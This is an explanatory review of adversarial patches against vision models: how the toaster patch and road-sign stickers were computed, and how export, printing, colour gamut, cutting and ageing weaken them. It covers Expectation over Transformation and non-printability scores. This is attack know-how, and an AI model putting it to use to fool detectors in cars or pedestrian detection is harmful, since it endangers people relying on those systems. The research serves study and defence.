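# How making, printing and attaching an adversarial patch changes its effect on image classifiers

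## What is an adversarial patch, and what happens to it before a camera sees it?

An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern that, when in view, makes a vision model give a wrong answer about a scene it would otherwise recognise. Many patches are stickers. Someone computes the pattern, prints it, cuts it out and attaches it to an object. The attached pattern never exactly matches the file. Ink shifts the colours, a printer setting can change the size, cutting may remove a corner, and sunlight fades the print. Any of these changes may weaken the patch.

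The simplest target is an image classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole image. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Many classifiers in this field were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Much of the evidence on printed patches comes from two other kinds of model. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it, while a segmentation model labels every pixel. A result for one kind of model may not hold for another.

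Patches grew out of earlier work on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the basic case, in which an image that a model classifies correctly is altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gets it wrong. The alteration covers the whole image and changes each pixel only a little. Some of these images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. A patch instead changes one region by any amount and leaves most of the image alone, so a person can see it plainly.

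*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea in the form that later work adopted. The researchers photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then placed a round printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, which VGG16 labelled "toaster" with 99% confidence, even though the banana was still in full view.

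That 99% is the model's confidence about one photograph, not a success rate. The paper's success rates come from digital tests, in which the researchers pasted the patch at random positions into 400 ImageNet images for each patch size. Their physical evidence is the photograph, a video and a trial on Demitasse, a phone app whose model they had not used to compute the patch. The sticker had some effect on the app, but only when it filled a large part of the image. Brown and colleagues had printed it on a standard colour printer without adjusting the design for printable colours, and they suggested, but did not test, that this might explain the weaker result.

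Their explanation of why the patch works is also a conjecture, though a reasonable one. An ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a classifier has to learn which item is most salient. On this account, the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective.

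Tests of printed patches on classifiers are still few and small. *IAP* (2025), an attack with a much less visible patch, reached an average success rate of 70% in print, on five kinds of object with five images each. *Vision Transformers* (2025) digitally tested patches from object detection on a newer family of classifiers and left printed trials to future research.

### How the toaster patch was computed

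Brown and colleagues represent placing a patch in an image as an operator, A(p, x, l, t), where p is the patch, x is the image, l is the location and t is a transformation, such as rotating the patch by ten degrees or shrinking it to half size. The operator applies t to the patch, then replaces the pixels at l with the result. The output is an image the same size as x, which can be given to the classifier.

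The patch they were looking for is the solution of

p̂ = arg max over p of E [ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ],

with x drawn from X, t drawn from T and l drawn from L. The symbol ŷ stands for the target class, in this case "toaster", and Pr(ŷ | …) for the probability that the classifier gives to that class when it receives the patched image. X is a set of training images, T a distribution over transformations and L a distribution over locations. E is the average over random draws of all three, and "arg max over p" picks out the patch for which this average is highest.

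Because the objective averages the logarithm of the probability, it heavily penalises a patch that fails badly under some conditions. Suppose that one patch gets a "toaster" probability of 0.5 in each of two trial images, while another gets 0.99 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The second patch has a higher average probability (0.52 against 0.50) but a much lower average logarithm (about −1.50 against −0.69), so the first patch scores better on the objective.

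The researchers solved the problem in small steps. At each step they drew images, locations and transformations at random, calculated how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would change the result, and adjusted the pixels accordingly. This calculation needs access to the model's internals, so the attack is white-box. A black-box attack works without that access. The strongest version trained one patch against five ImageNet classifiers at once, including VGG16. Averaging over the images in X also makes the patch universal, meaning that it works across many images.

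Averaging over random changes is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to alter one image or object at a time. Their objective also penalizes changes that stray too far from the original's appearance. Brown and colleagues later dropped this penalty, except for some camouflaged patches, and also averaged over backgrounds.

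The choice of T matters a good deal for printing. Athalye and colleagues allowed for colour errors in their 3D-printed objects. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, they multiplied each channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15 either way. Brown and colleagues varied only the position, size and rotation of their patch, so they had not prepared it for shifts in colour, and Athalye and colleagues point out that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Although Brown and colleagues did vary rotation, the caption to their printable sticker advises keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

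### From the file to the attached patch

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: crafting the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and the attack itself. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), a study that put stickers on road signs, describes manufacturing as printing the pattern, cutting it out and placing it on the object. With computation and export before these three steps and ageing after them, a patch passes through six stages.

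Computation determines the patch's outline, its number of pixels and the colour of each pixel. Problems can start at this stage, because the basic objective doesn't limit the pattern to colours that a printer can make or detail that paper can hold. Eykholt and colleagues call the colour problem "fabrication error". A printer may be unable to make a computed colour, and even the colours it can make come out somewhat wrong.

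Export converts the array of pixels into a file that a printer accepts, and its settings are easy to overlook. Kurakin and colleagues describe theirs in unusual detail. They saved their sheets as lossless PNG files, combined them into a PDF using a conversion tool's default settings, and printed them at 600 dots per inch on an office printer that scaled every page to fit the paper. The scaling did no harm in their experiment because they used printed codes in the corners of each sheet to warp the photographs back to the original dimensions, a correction that a sticker on a wall doesn't get.

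Printing can change a patch's proportions as well as its size. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed a car-roof patch, meant to hide cars from an object detector, at 200 × 160 pixels and printed it at about 1189 × 841 millimetres (A0 size). The file is 1.25 times as long as it is wide, and the print is 1.41 times as long. If the pattern filled the sheet, it was stretched by about 13% along one side. Their other patch, a strip to lie beside the car, had the same 16-to-1 proportions in the file and in print. Copying a pattern from a published figure is riskier still. *Area is all you need* (2023) compared its own design with earlier clothing patterns copied as screenshots from PDFs, and it lists the patterns' size, orientation and repetition across the fabric as possible sources of error.

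Printing first changes a patch's colours. The inks and material can reproduce only a certain set of colours, called their gamut, and a colour outside it comes out as a different one inside it. Two prints of the same file may also differ, as Athalye and colleagues found with 3D printing. Counting altered pixels is a poor way to judge how much printing has changed a patch. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and photographs of the printed ones, but 78.26% also differed between successive photographs of an unchanged scene.

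Cutting can remove part of the pattern or leave a white margin around it. Attaching the patch can misplace or rotate it, trap air beneath it, or bend it around a curved surface. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), a study of person detectors, calls such slips "implementation errors" and models them digitally by shifting the patch three or five pixels and by removing 5% or 10% of it.

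Patches made of several sheets can be assembled incorrectly. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, report a similar error with a printed frame of reference marks meant to show the camera's position. The frame should have been square, but it was assembled with a width only 0.55 times its height. The ratio was the same at every camera distance, which suggested that the error was in the frame itself rather than the camera's view of it.

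After that, the patch ages. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) lists cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt as natural damage to outdoor traffic signs. The study bases new attacks on this damage and does not measure how an existing patch decays, but a sticker on a sign is exposed to the same weather.

### The line at the camera

The steps described so far change the patch itself. Viewing angle, lighting and the camera's own processing come afterwards and change only the picture of it. Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, make the same distinction between a digital-to-physical transition, where printers distort colour, and a physical-to-digital one, where cameras do too. When they photographed one scene with six cameras, the same print of a well-known patch hid the person from the detector with only one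 of them.

In a finished photograph the boundary is harder to find, because some faults of manufacture look just like conditions of viewing. Size is the clearest case. Shrestha and colleagues give the standard relation for the length of an object in an image,

L_px = f · L / d,

where L is the object's real length, d its distance from the camera and f the focal length in pixels. With f at 1,000, a patch 20 centimetres wide is 100 pixels wide at a distance of 2 metres. Print it at 10 centimetres and it shrinks to 50 pixels. Leave it at 20 and step back to 4 metres, and it again measures 50.

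A patch printed too small can look the same size in an image as a correctly printed patch seen from farther away. But distance shrinks the object along with the patch, whereas the printing error shrinks only the patch, so it covers less of the object. This difference can be decisive for a classifier. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph to the road sign and resized the crop before classification. This restores the apparent size of a distant patch, though not its lost detail, but it doesn't correct a patch that was printed too small for its sign.

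Colour and shape can cause similar confusion. Dull ink can look like dim light, and a print squeezed in one direction can look like a patch seen at an angle. Measuring the print with a ruler, or scanning it flat before attaching it, identifies the cause in most cases.

### One equation for the changes

A simplified form of the equation that Shrestha and colleagues use to put a decal into an aerial photograph has a place for every change so far:

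x' = (1 − α)x + α·C(T(δ))

The original image is x, and x' is the image with the patch in it. The patch file is δ, which Brown and colleagues call p. T is the geometric change, which moves, scales, turns or bends the pattern, and C is the colour change. The opacity α is the fraction of a pixel's colour that comes from the patch rather than the surface behind it. It is 0 outside the patch, 1 where the patch is solid, and between 0 and 1 at a soft edge or in translucent material. When T moves the pattern, the outline in α has to move with it.

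Suppose a pixel on a dark surface has a brightness of 0.2, the file specifies 0.9, and the printer reaches only 0.7. An opaque patch gives 0.7, while a translucent one with α = 0.8 gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.60. The printer therefore lowers the brightness by 0.2 and the translucent material lowers it by another 0.1, and the equation represents these two effects separately. Without C, and with α restricted to 0 and 1, the equation reduces to Brown and colleagues' operator, with l and t both included in T.

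| Change | Term | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the computation | δ | The pattern is a poor one from the start |
| Printing error, fading, tinting | C | Each colour turns into another |
| Translucent material, blending into the surface | α | Falls below 1 across the patch |
| Wrong size or proportions | T | Scales the pattern, equally or unequally |
| Loss of fine detail | T | Resampling averages neighbouring pixels |
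| Bending, wrinkling, stretching | T | Moves each point by a different amount; shadows in the folds also alter C |
| Missing piece | α | Falls to 0 there, and the surface shows |
| Dirt or an object on top | C | The covering colour replaces the patch's own |
| Wrong position or rotation | T | Shifts or turns the pattern |

Shrestha and colleagues also included lighting in C, along with ink and material, and drew a new random C at every optimisation step. This is again EOT, with the printing process as one of the transformations.

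The equation treats the patch as a flat overlay, which suits a flat print seen from the front better than one seen at an angle. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared two kinds of simulation with matched photographs of real patches in seven scenes. One simulation warped the patch and pasted it in as a flat image, and its attack success rates were 93.54% consistent with the photographs. The other used a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and was 99.30% consistent. In close, oblique views, the flat method could predict high success for patches that almost never worked.

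### Counting successes and losses

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that the model misclassifies once the patch is added. Images that the model gets wrong without the patch do not count, because the patch did not cause those errors. Eykholt and colleagues count a photograph only if the model correctly classifies the clean object from the same distance and angle.

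Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure how much a later change weakens an attack. It is the share of successful adversarial images that are classified correctly again after the change. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and adding a digital patch makes it misclassify 80 of them, for an attack success rate of 0.80. If the model classifies 24 of those 80 images correctly again after the patch is printed, the destruction rate is 24/80, or 0.30.

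After printing, 56 of the 80 images still fool the model, so the success rate is 0.56 if the model still classifies the other 20 images correctly. If printing causes the model to misclassify five of them, the success rate is 0.61, while the destruction rate remains 0.30. The digital-to-physical gap, the difference between the success rates before and after printing, would then be 0.19 instead of 0.24.

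The destruction rate can be low even when the patch has stopped working, because it counts only images that return to the correct label. If a print or photograph is so poor that the model would misclassify any object in it, no image returns to the correct label and the rate is zero, although the pattern may no longer have any effect. This problem can be detected by printing and photographing clean images in the same way and checking whether the model still classifies them correctly.

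An attack's success rate also depends on which errors count as success. A targeted attack must make the model give one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Eykholt and colleagues put a printed sticker on a coffee mug to make Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, classify it as a cash machine. On the same photographs, the targeted success rate was 71.4% and the untargeted rate was 100%.

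Any object stuck over part of a scene can cause a model to make errors, whatever its pattern. Testing an ordinary printed design of the same size, called a size-matched control, separates the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene. In digital tests on the object detector RetinaNet, one of Shrestha and colleagues' optimised decals had a success rate of 0.053. An ordinary design of the same size reached 0.034, which leaves 0.019 for the adversarial pattern itself.

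## What can go wrong while the patch is being computed?

Computing a patch fits it to a chosen set of images, models, sizes and angles. The patch may work almost perfectly within that set and fail outside it, even before it is printed. Adversarial examples had this weakness before patches existed. In the first years of research on them, two groups argued that ordinary changes of view would make such examples largely harmless.

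### The argument that ordinary views destroy the effect

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested three ImageNet classifiers digitally. For each image, they looked for the smallest perturbation (a faint change to the pixels) that would push the correct label out of the classifier's top five guesses. The share of images with the correct label in the top five fell from 78–87% to about 1% or less. When they then cropped each altered image to the object and resized the crop to fit the classifier's input, the share rose to 78–83%.

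Their explanation starts from the observation that a classifier behaves almost linearly for small changes to an object it recognises. Its score for the cropped image then splits into two parts:

w · T(x + r) = w · T(x) + w · T(r)

Here x is the original image, r the perturbation, T the crop and w the weights of the linear approximation. The classifier learned from objects at many sizes and positions, so cropping barely lowers the first term. It did not learn to recognize the perturbation across such changes, so cropping shrinks the second term. After a crop, the perturbation had to be at least five times as large to cause an error again.

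An attacker who expects the image to be cropped can compute the perturbation on the cropped image. Luo and colleagues also tried this, and it worked for that crop. On AlexNet, one of the three classifiers, top-five accuracy fell from 82% to 2%. But shifting the crop slightly brought it back to 77%, and pasting the altered object back into the full photograph brought it back to 75%. These perturbations were the weakest that would work, so even a small loss of strength could make them fail.

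Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested the argument on printed stop signs. They used three methods to compute perturbations against the object detector YOLO, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres for one method, from 51% to 93% for another, and from 78% to 82% for the third.

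They also computed perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, but they scored those photographs with YOLO as well, so the results do not show how a classifier would have responded. One of these patterns worked better from farther away, possibly because it was coarser. Its destruction rate was 70% at 0.5 metres and 22% at 1.5 metres. The sample was tiny, though. YOLO found only 30% of the 30 unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the 22% is probably two signs out of nine. The result still fits the broader claim by Lu and colleagues that a perturbation works best at one particular distance.

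In a road test, Lu and colleagues fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right, so a car that took a majority vote over successive frames would still have recognised the sign. They left open whether anyone could make examples that work in most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

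Both groups had tested perturbations computed for a single view. Their results are good evidence that such perturbations are fragile, but do not show whether perturbations computed differently could be robust.

An altered image that fools a classifier with high confidence on the computer can also fail once it is printed. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images for the classifier Inception-v3 in two trials, one with randomly chosen images and one with only those that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. When the images were made with a method that builds the perturbation in many small steps, 40% of the successful ones in the random trial stopped fooling the classifier after being printed and photographed, compared with 60% in the high-confidence trial. With a simpler one-step method, the share was 12.5% in the random trial and 5.1% in the high-confidence trial. Kurakin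 and colleagues suggested that the many-step method reaches high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that printing and photography destroy.

### Computing for many views at once

Athalye and colleagues responded to both groups with EOT, which computes a pattern that works on average over random changes of view. They attacked Inception-v3 and picked the target labels at random from the incorrect ones. They measured success as the share of views to which the classifier gave the target label, including views in which it might have misclassified the unaltered object anyway.

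| Test | Examples | Views of each | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, digital | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 3D objects, simulated | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Turtle, 3D-printed | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Baseball, 3D-printed | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

For the flat images, the random changes included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts in position, small changes in brightness, and noise. The test views came from the same ranges used in the computation, so 96.4% is the success rate within those ranges.

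Athalye and colleagues simulated objects from ten 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels for each. They recoloured each object's surface and let it turn to any angle. The average success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, and the attack worked far less well on some objects than on the rest.

For the two printed objects, the random changes also included lighting, camera noise and colour errors. The turtle's target label was "rifle" and the baseball's was "espresso". Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. Overall, the classifier mislabelled the turtle 98% of the time and the baseball 90% of the time. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

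This settles Lu and colleagues' question, at least about whether a printed pattern can work at all. It is weaker evidence about how often one will work, because the test used only two objects and someone chose the viewpoints by walking around them. The pattern also covered each object's whole surface, whereas a sticker covers one part of it.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who had all worked on the stop-sign study, soon produced robust examples of their own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. These fooled two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, both digitally and as physical objects, but required large perturbations.

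### Why a wider range of views needs a larger change

Athalye and colleagues also report that, as a general rule, an adversarial example needs a larger perturbation to withstand a wider range of transformations. For example, withstanding rotation by up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

The linear approximation shows why working in several views can require a larger perturbation. Suppose that a perturbation r must raise the target label's score by m in every view. In view t, it raises the score by about g_t · r, where g_t is the gradient, the direction in which the score climbs fastest. Suppose also that every gradient has length 1. With a single view, the shortest perturbation is m·g₁, whose length is m. With two views whose gradients are at right angles, it is m(g₁ + g₂), whose length is √2·m. With n views whose gradients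 are all at right angles to each other, the length is √n·m, so 25 such views need a perturbation five times as long as a single view does.

Real views are seldom so unrelated. Adding a view requires little extra perturbation when the views' gradients nearly agree, but if the gradients conflict, there may be no small perturbation that works in all of the views. The measurements are consistent with this, since the average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for the simulated 3D objects as for the flat images, although the two tests differed in more than the range of views.

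A patch's pixels can already take any colour, so the attacker can only enlarge the patch to compensate for a wider range of conditions. A wider range therefore tends to mean either a larger patch or a lower success rate. Some transformations make every pattern fail. Athalye and colleagues give the example of one that replaces every pixel with a random value.

### Training for the wrong conditions

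Adding more kinds of variation therefore does not always improve a patch, and a digital experiment by Woo and Lee shows how hard it can be to tell whether it has. They computed two sets of patches against YOLOv3, an object detector they had trained to find cars in aerial images. For the first set, they used random changes in geometry and colour. For the second, they added simulated weather, choosing at random for each image from brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and no change.

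Their main measure was the average percentage by which a patch lowers the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object. A patch on the car's roof lowered the score by 72.59% without weather training and 53.76% with it. Weather training also made the patch less effective in simulated weather, where the reduction was 64.09% without it and 54.44% with it. The same was true of the other two arrangements, with strips placed around or beside the car, on both kinds of test image. Woo and Lee concluded that weather training was unnecessary and possibly harmful.

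Their second measure contradicts this. Mean average precision (mAP) combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, so a lower value means a stronger attack. With the roof patch, mAP was 5.98% without weather training and 4.10% with it. Weather training lowered mAP in all six comparisons, but it also gave a smaller reduction in objectness in all six. Because the two measures disagree, the safest reading is that weather training did not reliably help.

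Woo and Lee suggest that different kinds of weather lead to conflicting changes to the patch, and that fog and rain partly hide it while it is being optimised, but they did not test either idea. Some of the simulated conditions were extreme. The darkening step multiplied an image's lightness by a random factor between 0 and 1, so about one training image in 70 kept less than a tenth of its lightness. An image that dark is almost useless for optimising a patch that people will photograph in daylight.

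A patch may also be less effective if the attacked classifier differs from the one used to compute it. When Luo and colleagues limited their perturbations to ones that were at most slightly visible, top-five accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% on the classifier used to compute the perturbation, but stayed at 40% or more on the other classifiers.

### One patch for every scene

Making a patch universal adds a similar difficulty, because the patch has to work across many images as well as many views. In preliminary trials, Athalye and colleagues found that perturbations computed to work on many images were not automatically robust to changes of view.

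Shrestha and colleagues used simulated aerial images to measure how much effectiveness a patch loses when it must be universal. They attacked SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, using 24 views of vehicles from almost directly above. They divided the overlap between the region the model marked as vehicle and the true vehicle region by the two regions' combined area. An attack succeeded if it lowered this ratio from at least 0.5 to below 0.5.

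Some patches were each computed for a single image and tested on that same image. The universal patches were computed from 855 training examples and had to work on vehicles outside that set. All the patches represented a decal two metres wide.

| Patch | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One image, unconstrained | 1.000 | 47.0% |
| One image, printable | 1.000 | 26.2% |
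| Universal, unconstrained | 0.583 | 6.5% |
| Universal, printable | 0.417 | 3.0% |

The success rates correspond to 24, 24, 14 and 10 of the 24 images. Unlike the success rates, the last column shows that a patch fitted to one image made the model lose much of the vehicle beyond the patch's edges, while a universal patch mostly affected the area it covered. Printability constraints also weakened the single-image patches, but the success rate does not show this because it was 1.000 both with and without them.

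The single-image patches also had an easier test, because they were not tested on new images. Shrestha and colleagues treat those results as an upper limit, not a realistic attack. To see how much the new images mattered, they scored another universal patch on its own training examples. It removed 3.3% of vehicle pixels outside its edges on those examples and 2.2% on new vehicles. Both figures are far below the single-image result of 47.0%, so most of the loss seems to come from making one patch work on many images.

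The drop from 0.583 to 0.417 is harder to interpret. The printable patch was limited in fine detail and overall design as well as colours, and its computation included simulated printing and a second target, the object detector RetinaNet. Any of these could have lowered its success rate.

The 24 views were also favourable. On the full set of 2,534 test examples, which included oblique and distant views, the success rate was 0.265 for the unconstrained universal patch, 0.127 for the printable one, and 0.082 for a plain grey square of the same size.

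### Different runs give different patches

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a computation, and changing it produces a different patch from the same settings.

Shrestha and colleagues first compared two versions of their universal patch, which differed only in the colours they could use, running each once. The version limited to measured printer colours did better on all six conventional segmentation models tested. They then ran each version with three seeds. The printer-colour version was clearly better on only three of the six models, where its worst run beat the other version's best. The ranges overlapped on two more models, and the other version did better on average on the sixth.

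On SegFormer-B0, the three runs with printer colours had success rates from 0.127 to 0.172, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.018. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.018, or about 0.025. If a study computes one patch with each of two equally good methods, their success rates on this model could easily differ by 0.03.

Three seeds are still few. Six results can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation has a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The seeds also varied only the computation, and changing the test images or the trained models would add further variation.

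Not every method is this sensitive to the seed. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, ran their method with four seeds against the detector YOLOv5, in digital tests, and found similar results each time. The spread between seeds has to be measured for each method and model, which requires more than one patch per condition. Photographing the same patch before and after a physical change keeps the seed the same in both results, but it doesn't show whether another patch would have lost as much of its effect.

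A run can also fail outright, which may make the model look robust. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two segmentation models with the same decoder, one built on the network ConvNeXt-T and the other on Swin-T. The Swin-T patch had a success rate of 0.005, against 0.003 for an ordinary design of the same size. But the loss, which the computation is supposed to reduce, had risen by 8% over the run, so the low success rate doesn't show that Swin-T was almost immune.

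One likely cause was the loss function, which used the model's probability p that a pixel belonged to a vehicle. The gradient of such a loss contains the factor p(1 − p). For a typical vehicle pixel outside the patch, Swin-T's predictions were so confident that this factor was about 0.0003, leaving almost no gradient to guide the computation. The researchers switched to log-odds, which do not flatten out in this way, and also changed how the computation chose colours. The success rate rose to 0.059. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

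Stopping too early can also give misleading results. When Shrestha and colleagues compared increasingly strict realism constraints, a middle level appeared to work best after 400 steps, but that peak was absent at 3,000 steps.

### Errors in the exported file

Saving a patch can change its colours slightly. The computation usually treats each colour value as a continuous number from 0 to 1, while an ordinary image file stores it as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding shifts a value by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale.

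Rounding colour values to whole levels can matter for a faint perturbation. In the weakest attacks by Kurakin and colleagues, no colour value changed by more than two levels, so a rounding error of half a level would have been a quarter of the largest change allowed. They avoided the problem by working in whole levels from the start. Rounding should hardly affect a patch, which uses the full range of colours. Athalye and colleagues allowed for printing to shift colours by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 75 times as large as a half-level rounding error.

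File compression is a more serious risk. Kurakin and colleagues tested several changes digitally on 1,000 altered images. Changing brightness and contrast gave destruction rates below 5% for two of their attack methods and below 20% for the third. JPEG compression, blur and noise did more damage, with destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the many-step methods. Those perturbations were faint and spread over the whole image, so a bold patch would probably lose less. Saving the patch in a lossless format such as PNG removes the risk.

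Automatic page scaling changes the patch's physical size. An A4 page scaled to fit the height of US Letter paper shrinks to 94% of its original length and width, so a 20-centimetre patch prints at 18.8 centimetres and loses about 12% of its area. An A3 page scaled to fit A4 loses half its area.

The recorded size may be wrong too. Shrestha and colleagues found that their software had taken a decal's size from a settings file instead of from the patch. The number looked plausible and the program gave no error message.

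## How does printing change a patch's colours, and does it matter?

Even an intact image file can contain colours that the printer cannot make. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, whereas ink absorbs part of the light that falls on the paper, and ink cannot reproduce many of the most vivid screen colours. Such colours may have weakened Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker. Researchers have since measured the colour error fairly well, but there is much less evidence on how much it weakens a patch. Most of that evidence comes from simulations or from faint perturbations that cover a whole image.

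### From the colour in the file to the colour on paper

Shrestha and colleagues point out that a printer's gamut, the range of colours it can print, changes with the material it prints on. Colour-management software uses a device profile to convert the colours in the file into ones the printer can make.

The software can treat colours outside the gamut in two main ways. Clipping keeps printable colours unchanged and moves each unprintable one to the edge of the gamut. Compression shrinks the whole range of colours until it fits. Suppose a printer has a maximum vividness of 0.7 and a patch has areas of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Clipping gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, so the boundary between the two most vivid areas disappears. Compression gives about 0.39, 0.62 and 0.70, so both boundaries remain, though weaker. However, it also dulls the 0.5 area, which the printer could have reproduced exactly.

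CIELAB is the usual scale for measuring such colour errors. It describes a colour by its lightness L*, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and two coordinates, a* (green to red) and b* (blue to yellow). A colour's distance from neutral grey is its chroma, C* = √(a*² + b*²), and its direction from grey is its hue.

The straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB is a rough guide to how different they look, but it exaggerates differences between vivid colours. The CIEDE2000 formula corrects for this and for some smaller distortions:

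ΔE00 = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H) ]

Here ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, after a small adjustment to a*. Each S is a weight that depends on the two colours, and R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues. A ΔE00 of about 1 is close to the smallest difference a person can see between two samples side by side. A value above 10 means two colours are plainly different, but its exact size is less reliable because the formula's designers fitted it to small differences.

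Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on the printer and material they planned to use, scanned it, straightened the scan using printed corner markers, and measured each colour. The median colour difference (ΔE00) between the file and the scan was 14.4, and the 95th percentile was 24.9. Mean chroma fell by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

The loss of chroma probably explains only part of the error. If a colour's chroma dropped from 60.1 to 32.7 while its lightness and hue stayed the same, ΔE00 would be the chroma difference, 27.4, divided by the weight S_C. This weight is 1 + 0.045 × 46.4, or about 3.09, where 46.4 is the average of the two chromas, so ΔE00 would be about 8.9. The measured median is well above 8.9, which suggests that many colours also changed in lightness or hue.

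These figures come from one chart printed on one printer, and they include any scanner error. They also measure how different the colours look to a person. A vision model might be more or less sensitive to a colour shift than a person is, so a large ΔE00 does not by itself mean that a patch has lost its effect.

### Why counting changed pixels says little about colour

Biton and colleagues printed three patches on an industrial printer worth about $35,000 and photographed them with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. They found that 99.34% of pixels differed from the digital file, and took this as a sign of how badly printing reproduces colour.

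The count of changed pixels doesn't support that conclusion, because a pixel that changes by one level out of 255 counts the same as one that turns from black to white. With the stereo camera, about 89% or 90% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so printing a patch raised the count by only about ten percentage points.

They also measured the largest change in any pixel, which separates the two cases better. It averaged 221 levels for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs. The smallest value for a printed patch (197) was higher than the largest for a repeated photograph (125). A photograph of a printed patch therefore differs from the file by more than camera noise.

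This still doesn't isolate the ink's effect, because the largest change depends on a single pixel. If the photograph and the file are misaligned by one pixel, a sharp black-and-white edge produces a change of up to 255 levels, even if every colour printed perfectly. Room lighting and the camera's colour processing add further differences. A chart avoids the alignment problem because each of its colours fills a uniform area, so the chart measurement by Shrestha and colleagues is much better evidence of how a printer changes colours.

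### Penalising colours that are hard to print

An attacker who knows which colours are printable can discourage the others while computing the patch. The non-printability score (NPS) dates from 2016, when Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, used printed eyeglass frames to attack face recognition. The score starts from a list P of printable colours:

NPS(δ) = Σᵢ Π_{c in P} |δᵢ − c|

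Here δᵢ is the colour of pixel i, and |δᵢ − c| is its distance from the printable colour c, calculated from their red, green and blue values. The formula multiplies together each pixel's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products for the whole pattern. If a pixel matches any printable colour, one of its distances is zero, so the pixel adds nothing to the score.

Suppose a pixel is bright red, with red, green and blue values of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and the list of printable colours contains only a purple, (0.6, 0.1, 0.5), and a yellow, (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). The pixel's distance to the purple is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and its distance to the yellow is 0.8, so its score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Halfway to the purple, at (0.75, 0.1, 0.3), the score is about 0.21, and at the purple it is 0. The computation minimises the attack's loss plus the total score multiplied by a chosen weight,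 so a pixel keeps an unprintable colour only if that colour helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty.

*DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of person detectors, uses a variant that counts only the distance to the nearest printable colour, which is 0.5 for the red pixel. Adding a third colour at a distance of 0.5 halves the product of the distances to 0.2, although the printer is no closer to making the red, while the nearest distance stays at 0.5. If the list had 30 colours, all 0.5 away, the product would be about one billionth, and the penalty would practically vanish unless its weight were enormous.

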